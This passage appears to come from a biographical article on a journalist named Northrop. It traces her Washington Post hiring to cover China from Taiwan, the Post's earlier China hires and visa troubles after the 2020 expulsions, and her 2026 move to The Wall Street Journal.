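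The Post also expected her to collaborate with its national security and technology reporters in the United States. This suited her earlier reporting on export controls, which had involved officials in Washington as well as traders in Shenzhen. The Post cited her articles on the chip trade with Russia and on American private equity in Chinese surveillance as examples of "revelatory work". It said the Wynn Resorts series was only part of the work that won her the SOPA award.

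The Post had planned to cover China from Beijing, not Taiwan. In February 2020 it hired Eva Dou from The Wall Street Journal for a new position covering Chinese business and technology. According to the announcement in *Washington Post hires WSJ's Dou to cover China biz and technology* (Roush, 2020), she was to join the bureau chief, Anna Fifield, and another correspondent, Gerry Shih, in Beijing. The Chinese government ordered the expulsions less than a month later.

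The Post was still trying to return to China when it hired Meaghan Tobin in December 2022, also to cover business and technology. It planned to base her in Taiwan "at least initially" while it tried to persuade the Chinese authorities to grant visas for Beijing, Roush (2022) reported. Lily Kuo, the China bureau chief, was also in Taiwan, as were Shepherd and two researchers. A third researcher, Lyric Li, worked from Seoul.

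The Post announced Northrop's appointment a year and a half after Tobin's, and this time it mentioned neither visas nor a return to Beijing. The paper may have stopped expecting to return soon, though it could also have left the subject out of a short hiring announcement. Shepherd had spent six years as a Beijing correspondent for Reuters and the Financial Times before joining the Post, according to Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires FT’s Shepherd as China correspondent*. Northrop had been working from Washington, so Taiwan brought her much closer to her subject, but it was not the posting in China she had hoped for as a student.

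The Post's announcement gave specialties for Dou and Tobin but not for Northrop. Her earlier work and the planned collaboration with technology reporters suggest that business and technology would be a large part of her job, but they don't show what she went on to publish. Roush's 2026 notice of her next job doesn't name any of her Post articles, and neither the announcement nor the notice quotes her views on AI or China policy.

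The Wall Street Journal hired Northrop less than two years after she joined the Post. Roush reported the appointment on 15 June 2026 and said she would cover China, but did not give a start date, location or reason for the move. Profiles that still call her a Post correspondent are out of date, as is her staff page at The Wire China, which mentions her move to the Post but not to the Journal.
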